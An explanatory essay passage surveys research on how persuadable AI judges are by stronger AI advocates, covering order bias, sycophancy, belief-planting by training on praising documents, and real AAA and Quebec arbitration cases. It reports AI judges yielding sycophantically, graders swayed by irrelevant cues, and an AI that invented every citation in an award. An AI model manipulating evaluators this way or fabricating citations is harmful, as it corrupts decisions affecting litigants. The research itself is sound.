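In some experiments, larger models were no more persuasive than smaller ones. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on short tasks, such as deciding whether a remark was sarcastic. Two models first answered separately. If they disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. The researchers measured influence from 0, if the model that answered again never changed its answer, to 1, if it always adopted the other model's answer.

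Most scores were above 0.5, so the models were easily persuaded. Larger models looked more persuasive overall, but mainly because they were good at persuading copies of themselves. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, size gave no systematic advantage. The small models in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families did at least as well as the large ones, but Alibaba's small Qwen model had little success against its larger counterpart.

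The listener affected scores more than the speaker did, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between listeners and 0.10 between speakers. Confident listeners could still be swayed. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model almost always gave the same answer to the sarcasm questions when it worked alone, yet its average influence score as a listener on those questions was 0.89. This suggests that a party with money to spend may gain more from finding out what persuades a particular evaluator than from buying a larger model.

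The quality of the explanation still mattered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was among the most persuasive models in the study, although three others were larger. When the researchers swapped its explanations with those of a Llama model more than three times its size, both models gave more weight to the explanations gpt-oss had written, regardless of which model appeared to present them.

In these tasks, unlike in a two-sided hearing, the listener heard from only one advocate, who argued against its answer. Suttle and Lillis point out that a model can change its answer in response to a one-sided argument without being able to evaluate it. A poor evaluator might therefore yield to almost anyone in a one-sided hearing but give a better advocate little advantage in a two-sided one. The study also used compressed versions of open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so its results may not carry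 over to the commercial models that parties and tribunals would use.

Results for newer models are just as uneven. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 strongly persuaded Google's open model Gemma 4-31B in two experiments, with effects of 0.67 and 0.48, but had an effect of −0.30 in a third. Claude Opus 4.6 had no measurable effect on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A party that tested its advocate on one evaluator could therefore badly misjudge how the advocate would do before another.

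How persuasive a model is can also depend on which side it has to argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded which positions four models favoured on 145 contested questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and found that the models were more persuasive when they defended those positions. If the contractor's expensive model tends to read notice clauses generously, the contractor may lose part of the advantage it paid for when the model has to argue for a strict reading.

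When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second also had a significant advantage, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found with human readers.

### From shifted opinions to decided cases

Legal advocacy differs from the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. They measured how far people moved along a scale after hearing one side, but an arbitrator usually hears both sides and must choose between them. Their participants could also talk to the model. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A legal brief is closer to the written message, so the gains from larger models may also be smaller for briefs.

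A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained only 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions. Submissions may similarly lose some of their effect on a human arbitrator who decides weeks after reading them, but an AI evaluator normally has the full text in its context when it decides.

Even so, a small average shift can change many results if the cases are close. Suppose an evaluator scores every case from 0 to 100 and finds for the contractor when the score is above 50. A shift of 1.59 points towards the contractor changes the result only in cases that would otherwise have scored between 48.41 and 50. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 3% of cases. If the standard deviation is 5, because the parties have settled the lopsided disputes, it is about 12%.

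## How far AI judges follow the better advocate

Suttle and Lillis's experiment is the most direct evidence so far on whether better advocacy can win decisions from an AI judge. They tested AI judges only on close cases, where better arguments are most likely to change the result.

### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

If the law clearly favours one party, a competent judge should reach the right answer whoever argues the case. Suttle and Lillis therefore chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Each case summary gave the facts in three paragraphs and the two sides' legal arguments in two more.

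Four models acted as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote the strongest honest argument it could for each party in at most 300 words, five times from the facts alone and five times with the summary of the parties' actual arguments. That produced 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in all.

The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models, most of them in two versions, one with more reasoning than the other. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, each from a different advocate. The judge reasoned step by step and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials, assigning advocates to sides at random and giving every judge the same combinations of arguments.

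### How often the stronger advocate won

The researchers define pairwise persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. Suppose one advocate wins 85 of 116 trials and the other wins 31. The difference is 54, and dividing it by 232 gives 0.233. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this score as a judge when the strongest advocate faced the weakest, which means that it sided with the stronger one 73% of the time.

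Persuadability, averaged over all six pairings of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge. So in a typical pairing the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time (the paper's text gives the upper figure as 71%).

The lowest of these values are probably somewhat too high. Each pairing had about 100 trials, and a judge that tossed a coin would rarely split them exactly 50 to 50. Because the formula counts any imbalance as persuasion, such a judge would score about 0.04. But the advocates' effect was statistically significant for all 20 judges, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time, which chance explains poorly.

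GPT-5.1 was generally the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest. GPT-4o was more than a year older than the other three models. Persuadability was usually lowest when Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued against Gemini 3 Pro, because the two were about equally persuasive. A party with an outdated model was therefore at a serious disadvantage, but two parties using different up-to-date models would have been close to equal.

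The choice of judge mattered too. The large closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had average scores of about 0.10 to 0.13, while the large open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B, scored 0.14 to 0.20. Courts may prefer open-weight models because they can run them on their own computers and keep case files private, but those models may be easier to persuade.

Suppose the contractor had the strongest advocate in the experiment and the subcontractor had the weakest. By the formula given earlier, the contractor's chance of winning would rise from 40% with equal advocates to about 58% if Gemini 3 Pro were the judge, and to about 85% if DeepSeek's model without reasoning were. The tribunal's choice between these two models would change the subcontractor's chance by about 27 percentage points, more than the 18-point effect of the unequal advocates under Gemini.

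Suttle and Lillis found only mixed support for earlier findings that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. Among the closed models, the larger member of a family was usually less persuadable than the smaller one, but Qwen's small model was less persuadable than its large one. More reasoning tended to lower persuadability slightly in the large closed models and raise it in several smaller ones, though only one of the differences between reasoning settings was statistically significant.

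### Reversing the parties

A judge's decision shouldn't depend on which party's argument comes first. Suttle and Lillis repeated all the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The outcome changed in 11% of trials when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and in 58% when it was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning. (Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by then, so its successor took its place.)

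Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question. To measure this, the researchers had each judge decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree by chance up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so chance rather than order could explain all of the 11% of Gemini's outcomes that changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance could explain changes in at most about 6% of its outcomes, but 18% changed.

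Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affected almost all their judges beyond ordinary instability. They compare the share of outcomes that changed with the share of unusual answers (8% for Gemini), not with the higher rate at which two runs would disagree. The evidence is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of the smaller models, but weak for Gemini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5 nano's 58% is close to what random choice would produce.

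Some judges also favoured one position. In the paper's table, seven had a statistically significant preference, two for the first party and five for the second. The text lists Gemini as an eighth, although its figure is not significant. Mistral Small had the strongest preference, choosing the first party only 35% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 41% of the time.

Outside law, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the same tendency to favor whichever option it sees second. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries of texts in both orders. Its answers were inconsistent between the two orders in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, it chose the summary shown second both times, and in only one did it choose the summary shown first both times.

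However, a model's sensitivity to order can vary greatly between tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 chose between two summaries, and in 53% of pairs it picked the same position whichever summary was there. In the legal trials, reversing the parties changed only 16% of the same model's outcomes without reasoning and 24% with it. A tribunal would therefore have to test for order effects on the kind of case it hears.

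Better models seem less sensitive to order, but it still affects them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight AI judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the order changed. A very small Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts, while MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest judges, changed 14.7%. People can be at least as sensitive. In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues left free of rhetorical tricks, participants were right 75% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

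Money doesn't buy a better place in the order of arguments, but a fixed order could still favour repeat players. In disputes with tenants and debtors, landlords and debt collectors are usually the claimants. If the claimant's argument always came first, a judge that leaned towards the first party would help the same companies in every case, and one that leaned towards the second would hurt them.

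### Hearing one side only

Suttle and Lillis used one-sided hearings to find out which judges had resisted the better advocate because they had a view of their own, and which because they couldn't tell the arguments apart. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone. The researchers then gave it the same facts with one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the opposite result and recorded whether its answer changed.

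The table shows these results beside those from two-sided hearings. The first two-sided results come from trials in which the advocates worked only from the facts.

| Judge | Win rate of strongest advocate against weakest | Outcomes changed by reversing the parties | Answers changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
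| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Mistral Small | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano was the least persuadable judge in the two-sided trials, but a single argument presented alone changed its answer 82% of the time. Almost any argument apparently swayed it, so two opposing ones gave it little basis for choosing. Mistral Small showed much the same pattern. A richer party would gain little from submitting a better brief to such a judge, but only because the decision depends so little on either the brief or the merits.

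The large closed models gave fairly stable verdicts in both one-sided and two-sided hearings, which suggests that they relied on their own analysis. DeepSeek's verdicts shifted easily in one-sided hearings and strongly favoured the better advocate in two-sided ones. It could evidently distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones, but it had no stable judgement independent of them.

Suttle and Lillis also checked whether each judge favoured the same party throughout a case, whoever was arguing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference for one party in 13 of the 15 cases, while GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning did so in eight. The difference fits their explanation, but the pattern across all the judges was weak. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning is a much smaller model than Sonnet, yet it showed such a preference in 14 cases.

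If a tenant never responded and Qwen3-32B were the judge, the landlord's brief could probably overcome almost any doubts raised by the facts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its own answer in 93% of the one-sided trials.

In another version of the test, the judge could see its first answer in the conversation before reading the argument against that answer. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in this version, with the rate falling from 17% to 11%. The rate rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 29% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increases to sycophancy, the tendency of a model trained to be helpful to agree with its user. A tribunal that let only the losing party comment on a draft decision could give that party a large advantage if the judge were sycophantic.

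### A judge's own beliefs

It isn't always good for a judge to rely on its own view. Gemini may have kept its answers because its legal analysis was sound, or because its training gave it beliefs that no argument could change. Suttle and Lillis's cases can't show which explanation is right, because even the real judges disagreed about the right answer.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that AI models often fail to separate whether they agree with an argument from how well it is argued. They had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were from 1 to 7. One model gave a 1 to the bare statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and a 6 to the equally bare statement that it cannot. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither offers any evidence. The average gap between claims that differed in this way varied by model and type of claim,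 and reached 3.4 points.

A true statement arguably deserves to persuade more than a false one, so the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there was nothing true to know. After they trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training the model on critical documents instead moved the ratings the other way.

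The same bias appeared when models judged debates. The researchers gave two debaters speeches with the same structure, one defending a true claim and the other a false one. On harmful claims, such as stereotypes about social groups, GPT-4o mini scored the true side about two points higher and a small Llama model scored it 0.6 points higher. Four sets of instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric whether or not the model agreed with the claim, did not remove the bias from ratings of harmful and misleading claims. Asking for an explanation sometimes made it worse. Most of the models tested were small or old, so the bias may be weaker in the models that tribunals would choose now.

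A prior belief changes m, the starting odds in the formula for the contractor's chances, but not k, the sensitivity to argument. If an AI judge's training had made it strict about notice clauses, the contractor would start ahead whichever model wrote its brief. Money matters here if only one party can afford to discover the belief, for instance by testing the same model on many invented disputes.

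A party might also influence an AI judge's beliefs. Zahraei and colleagues warn that training a model on documents that praise a company will make it rate arguments for that company more highly. They did this deliberately with an invented person, but a developer could do it by accident. An AI judge that had learned about construction disputes mainly from large contractors' documents might share those contractors' assumptions.

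Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) that irrelevant persuasive cues can also raise the scores AI graders give. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false cue can change a verdict even when the grader can check the facts.

### What the stronger advocates did better

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the stronger advocates won through content or presentation by checking if their lead shrank when every advocate had the arguments from the real case. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the falls were small and none was statistically significant.

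A more direct test had each advocate argue against itself, with only one side given the real arguments. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued before four judges, for eight combinations of advocate and judge. The side with the real arguments won more often in all eight, but its win rate ranged only from 51% to 68%. Only the 68% result, for GPT-4o with DeepSeek as the judge, was statistically significant on its own.

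The researchers calculated that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance less than once in 200 attempts. That probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the calculation treats the contests as independent even though they used the same 15 cases and only two advocates. If the real arguments happened to be especially useful in a few cases, several judges would have responded to those same arguments.

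GPT-4o gained more from the real arguments than GPT-5.1 did. It won about 61% of its contests on average, compared with 54% for GPT-5.1. This gap would make sense if GPT-5.1, the stronger model, had already found many of the points on its own.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap this closes. With DeepSeek as judge, a win rate of 68% corresponds to a k·d of about 0.75, while the strongest advocate's 90% win rate against the weakest corresponds to about 2.2. Giving GPT-4o the real arguments therefore closed about a third of the gap between it and the strongest advocate. With the other three judges, the share ranged from just under a quarter to a little over a third. The rest may be due to style, but GPT-5.1 may also have chosen better among the available points or fitted them better to the facts.

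Models probably know much more American law than Irish law. If strong advocates win by making better legal points, their advantage should be larger in American cases, where they have more law to draw on and the judges can better recognise a good point. Persuadability was higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, it was 0.197 in the American cases and 0.068 in the Irish ones. The Irish figure is about what chance alone would produce in so few trials. But with only five cases from each of the three countries, the particular disputes may explain the difference as well as the law does.

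Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges had. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest. One put Gemini 3 Pro last, and the other put Claude Sonnet 4.5 last by a small margin.

The AI judges may therefore have disliked something in GPT-4o's writing that a lawyer wouldn't mind. But the two graduates agreed so little that their rankings are a weak standard for evaluating the AI judges. Their disagreement also suggests that a human arbitrator would find it hard to notice when an AI draft had followed the better advocate too readily.

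Making more arguments had no consistent effect across judges. When one advocate made more separate arguments than the other, it won 59% of the time before the small Qwen model with reasoning, but 43% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the 20 judges: the advocate with more arguments won more often before five of them and less often before three. A party that knew which model would judge its case could, with little effort, adjust the number of arguments in its brief to suit that model.

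These counts are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the counting, and when two research assistants each counted the arguments in 50 submissions, their counts matched for only one submission. One assistant tended to combine points that the other counted as separate arguments.

The kind of argument seemed to matter too. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. In the subcontractor's case, the contractor would stress the words "written notice", while the subcontractor might argue that the clause exists to give the contractor early warning, which the day-three email did. A preference for wording would help the contractor regardless of its budget. But advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so the weakness of their cases could explain the poor results. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose in only 36% of its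 submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates, which suggests that its choice of argument contributed to its success.

### From split appeals to ordinary disputes

Most disputes are easier than the 15 appeals, so a better advocate should make less difference in them. A landlord with a signed lease and clear proof of unpaid rent, for example, doesn't need a brilliant brief. But the experiment may understate the effect for evenly balanced cases, because most of the judges had a favourite party in most of the cases.

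The judges also received a neutral summary of the facts, and no advocate could add to it. The contractor's most valuable advantage might be finding a forgotten message in four years of correspondence, but the experiment didn't reward that. The advocates also couldn't reply to each other, so if the contractor overstated its case in 300 words, the subcontractor had no chance to say so. The lack of new evidence probably makes the experiment understate the advantage money can buy, while the lack of replies may make it overstate that advantage, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

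Suttle and Lillis used the advocate's identity as a proxy for the quality of its arguments. They didn't measure spending or vary how long an advocate reasoned, how many drafts it wrote or how much research it did. Their results show that a large difference between models can decide a case, but not how many cases an extra $300 of compute would win.

### Newer models and human judges

All the judges date from 2025. Newer models have since replaced the best of them, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on those. The closest test is *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), which had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases and decide each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant.

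The statement left 82% of GPT-5.5's verdicts unchanged, 78% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When verdicts did change, they often became harsher. With Claude Opus 4.6, 14% became harsher and 8% milder. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt or thought the statement was inconsistent with the evidence.

These models may be hard to sway with emotional appeals, but the study doesn't show whether they would follow a better advocate. GPT-5.4 wrote all the statements, and Wu didn't compare strong writers with weak ones. The jurors also had invented political views and personal histories, which a tribunal's AI judge would not normally have.

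In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the parties in simulated Chinese civil cases. Kimi-K2.5 acted as judge, and Qwen3.5-27B argued for both sides. A score measured how closely each simulated judgment matched the real one. In a 30-case test, strengthening the plaintiff's role raised the score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant's lowered it to 4.91.

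The researchers think a stronger plaintiff helped because it set out the claims and remedies more clearly, which the judge needed to write a good judgment. Another possible explanation is that plaintiffs may have won most of the real cases, in which case anything that favoured plaintiffs would have brought the simulated judgments closer to the real ones. Chen and colleagues didn't report how often each side won, so their experiment shows that the judge responded to stronger advocacy but not who gained from it.

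How human judges would compare is also unknown. *Judge AI* used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation, and others about one who had mocked the tribunal. The difference was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o did not. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a later study of cases with a predetermined correct answer, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, unaffected by sympathy.

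An AI judge may therefore be better than a human one at ignoring a sad story when the law is clear. But this is little evidence of how it would decide cases where the law leaves room for argument. GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5.1, sided with the strongest advocate over the weakest 72% of the time in the split appeals.

In *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article for the Law Society of Ireland's Gazette, Suttle writes that only experiments on human judges could show whether they are more or less persuadable than AI models. If human judges respond to good advocates as strongly as the models do, AI judges would reproduce an inequality that courts already have, but if human judges respond less, replacing them with AI would make that inequality worse.

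## Who has gained so far in courts and arbitration

The clearest example of AI helping to decide real legal disputes is still the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, and even there a human issues the award. Evidence about AI advocacy in the courts comes mainly from cases that human judges decided. It can suggest who has gained from arguing with AI, but not how much a stronger model would help a party before an AI judge.

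### Inside the AI Arbitrator

If either party declines to use the service, the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration. If both agree, each can check the summary of its own submissions. The American Arbitration Association says the system also writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and that the parties can send the arbitrator comments on it. The arbitrator can then edit the list of issues and give feedback on the system's analysis before it drafts the award.

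The comments give each party a second chance to argue. Suppose the timeline leaves out the subcontractor's email from day three. The owner may not realise that this matters, whereas the contractor's lawyers would quickly notice a similar omission that hurt their client. A cheap model could remove much of the owner's disadvantage, but only if the owner thinks to ask it what is missing from the timeline.

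The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator learned from more than 1,500 construction awards and from expert-labelled examples, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that such a system may repeat patterns in the old awards. If past arbitrators usually enforced notice clauses strictly, the system will probably do the same in its draft awards. The contractors who write such clauses would then benefit without buying any compute. Gorer also points to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

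The AI Arbitrator still handled only construction disputes in February 2026, according to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). It began taking commercial disputes later. The association estimates that the service cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, but its page on the service doesn't give the number of cases these estimates are based on or the share that claimants won. The service probably handles a small share of the association's cases. Parties filed 580,000 cases with the association in 2025, so even 1,000 AI-led cases would be less than 0.2% of a year's total.

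Lower costs help most with small claims. Suppose a subcontractor has a 50% chance of winning a $30,000 claim against a contractor, and arbitration would cost it $20,000. It could expect to recover only $15,000, so it wouldn't file. A 40% saving would cut the cost to $12,000 and make the claim worth bringing. If the association's estimates are right, making such claims worthwhile may be the service's main benefit to poorer parties, and this benefit doesn't depend on who argues better.

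Frequent users also have another kind of advantage because they can get to know the arbitrators, as Galanter's creditors got to know the court clerk. The association's page lists 17 human arbitrators for the service, so a contractor with dozens of cases could become familiar with many of them.

### Who gains from rehearsal

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association launched its Resolution Simulator, which lets one party rehearse its case in a construction dispute. The law firm Dechert expected a version for commercial disputes in June.

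One simulated decision could help the subcontractor more than the contractor, whose lawyers already knew that the notice clause mattered. If the decision depended on written notice, the subcontractor's owner would have a reason to search the first week's messages and might find the email from day three.

Choosing between two polished drafts takes many more runs. Suppose the simulator named only a winner, and one draft won 50% of the time and the other 60%. The contractor would need nearly 400 runs of each draft for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 40% to 70%, which adding a missing document might produce, would take only about 40 runs of each. The real simulator also explains its decisions, so users can learn more from each run than in this example. Still, an occasional user could get much of the benefit of finding missing content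 from a few runs, while refining the presentation would favour a party that can pay for hundreds of runs.

A simulation's accuracy also depends on how much the user knows about the other side's evidence. If the subcontractor's owner has never seen the minutes in which the foreman said the change would cost nothing extra, the simulator will make the case look stronger than it is. The association's announcement gives no figure for how often simulated decisions match real awards, so neither party can tell how far to trust a favourable simulation.

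### The Quebec award and the limits on AI decisions

In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a clinic had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health institution, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a time limit.

A Canadian court annulled an arbitral award in which AI had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to hand over the decision itself.

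The clinic gained a new hearing. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the court told the parties to choose another arbitrator within 60 days. The clinic could lose on the same point again, however, because the court also found the contract's 90-day notice period valid, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*.

The court also held that an arbitrator's mistake of law is not a reason to annul an award, which could leave a party with little protection from a persuadable evaluator. Suppose the contractor's well-written brief leads the AI to misread the notice clause in its draft, and the arbitrator signs it. If every citation is genuine, the subcontractor can point only to a mistake of law. It could try to show that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI, but that would be hard to prove without invented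 cases in the award. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell whether an arbitrator had done this.

Experts interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) linked AI to an increase in challenges to awards. Challenging an award costs money, so this protection, too, may be easier for richer parties to use.

The European Union plans to regulate such systems in advance. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Providers will have to meet requirements including accuracy and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act doesn't specifically require providers to test whether a better-written brief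 changes the result.

### A surge of plaintiffs without lawyers

There is far more evidence on people who use AI to argue before human judges. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases with a self-represented party averaged about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly the same, so there is no clear sign that people were replacing lawyers with chatbots.

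Nearly all of the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff about doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The argument that AI narrows the gap is strongest for tenants and debtors who would otherwise lose by default, and the federal figures show no increase in such people defending themselves. But state and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, including most evictions, so federal figures are a poor test of that argument.

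Shah and Levy present evidence that AI caused the surge, but don't claim to have proved it. The surge was concentrated in case types where people often managed without lawyers before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from patent and product liability cases. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, some of which lawyers had written. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

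Georgetown Law's response to their paper offers other explanations. American households have fallen further into debt, and people sued over unpaid credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. Federal agencies also reduced enforcement in 2025, which may have left more people to sue on their own behalf.

The debt explanation fits poorly with the fall in self-represented defendants, although hardship could also stop plaintiffs from hiring lawyers. The change in enforcement may explain part of the 2025 jump, but the self-represented share of cases had already risen from about 11% to 14.5% in the financial year ending in September 2024.

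Georgetown Law also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for their detector didn't include legal text, and that such tools can wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. The detector flagged one of 800 older complaints, which suggests false alarms are rare in this setting. It may still miss AI text that a person has edited, which would make AI use look less common than it is.

AI probably contributed to the surge in pro se filings, but nobody has measured by how much. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that no one has established whether AI brings cases to court that would otherwise have stayed out.

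Self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 financial year. Almost all of the increase came from immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their delayed applications. Shah and Levy describe an online guide that recommended drafting the claim with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

These plaintiffs may have gained even if few won a judgment. If officials decided an application soon after the applicant sued, the applicant had what they wanted and the court would have had nothing left to rule on. The national statistics would not count such a case as a win.

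### More filings, similar results

Both self-represented litigants and lawyers now generate more work for the courts. By mid-2025, an average self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up 38% from the period before ChatGPT. (A docket entry records an event in the case, such as a motion, a response or an order.) In cases with lawyers, the average rose 23% to 22.5. Neither kind of case ended faster or slower than before.

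Results changed less. Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law points out that self-represented litigants now lose less often and settle more often, but the overall improvement is small. A plaintiff whose case is dismissed usually gets nothing, as with a loss, and dismissals and clear losses together fell only from 79% to 76%.

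The number of people affected changed much more than the percentages. Settlements in these cases rose from about 390 per quarter to more than 900, which may be the largest gain to self-represented litigants in the data. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. The data don't show how much the settlements were worth.

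### Complaints that look AI-written

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, compares complaints that look AI-written with others from the same period. Cohen-Sasson found a similar surge across about 2.8 million federal filings, then examined 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain statutory cases.

He scored each complaint on three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged those with high scores. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he used them as a baseline. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

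The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints of this kind filed after ChatGPT's release. The figures on results cover only cases that have ended.

| Measure | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Cases that judges dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff wins among clear judgments | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

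The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because three wins are too few to establish a rate. The difference in dismissals is statistically significant. The flagged complaints had more citations and looked more professional, yet they did worse.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI can supply legal language more easily than the particular facts that make a claim plausible. A chatbot may also agree too readily that its user has a good case. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. He thought she would have got some money if she had hired a lawyer. He represents the other side, so he is not a neutral witness, but defence lawyers rarely concede that a plaintiff had a viable claim.

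The flag may partly measure how carefully people used AI. It would probably miss someone who used a chatbot for legal research and then wrote the complaint in their own words, or someone who thoroughly rewrote a chatbot's draft. The comparison is therefore closer to one between people who filed recognisable AI text and everyone else, including some who used AI well.

The flagged plaintiffs were also less experienced. For 79.4% of them, this was their first case in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. They weren't clearly poorer. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and they had done so in 27.3% of flagged cases and 24.4% of unflagged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after. The surge therefore seems to include many people who could afford the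 filing fee, even if they couldn't afford a lawyer.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He has since won several procedural victories, including partly defeating a motion to dismiss. AI gave him access to a court, but he had technical skills that many tenants and debtors lack.

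### Why average results can't settle the question

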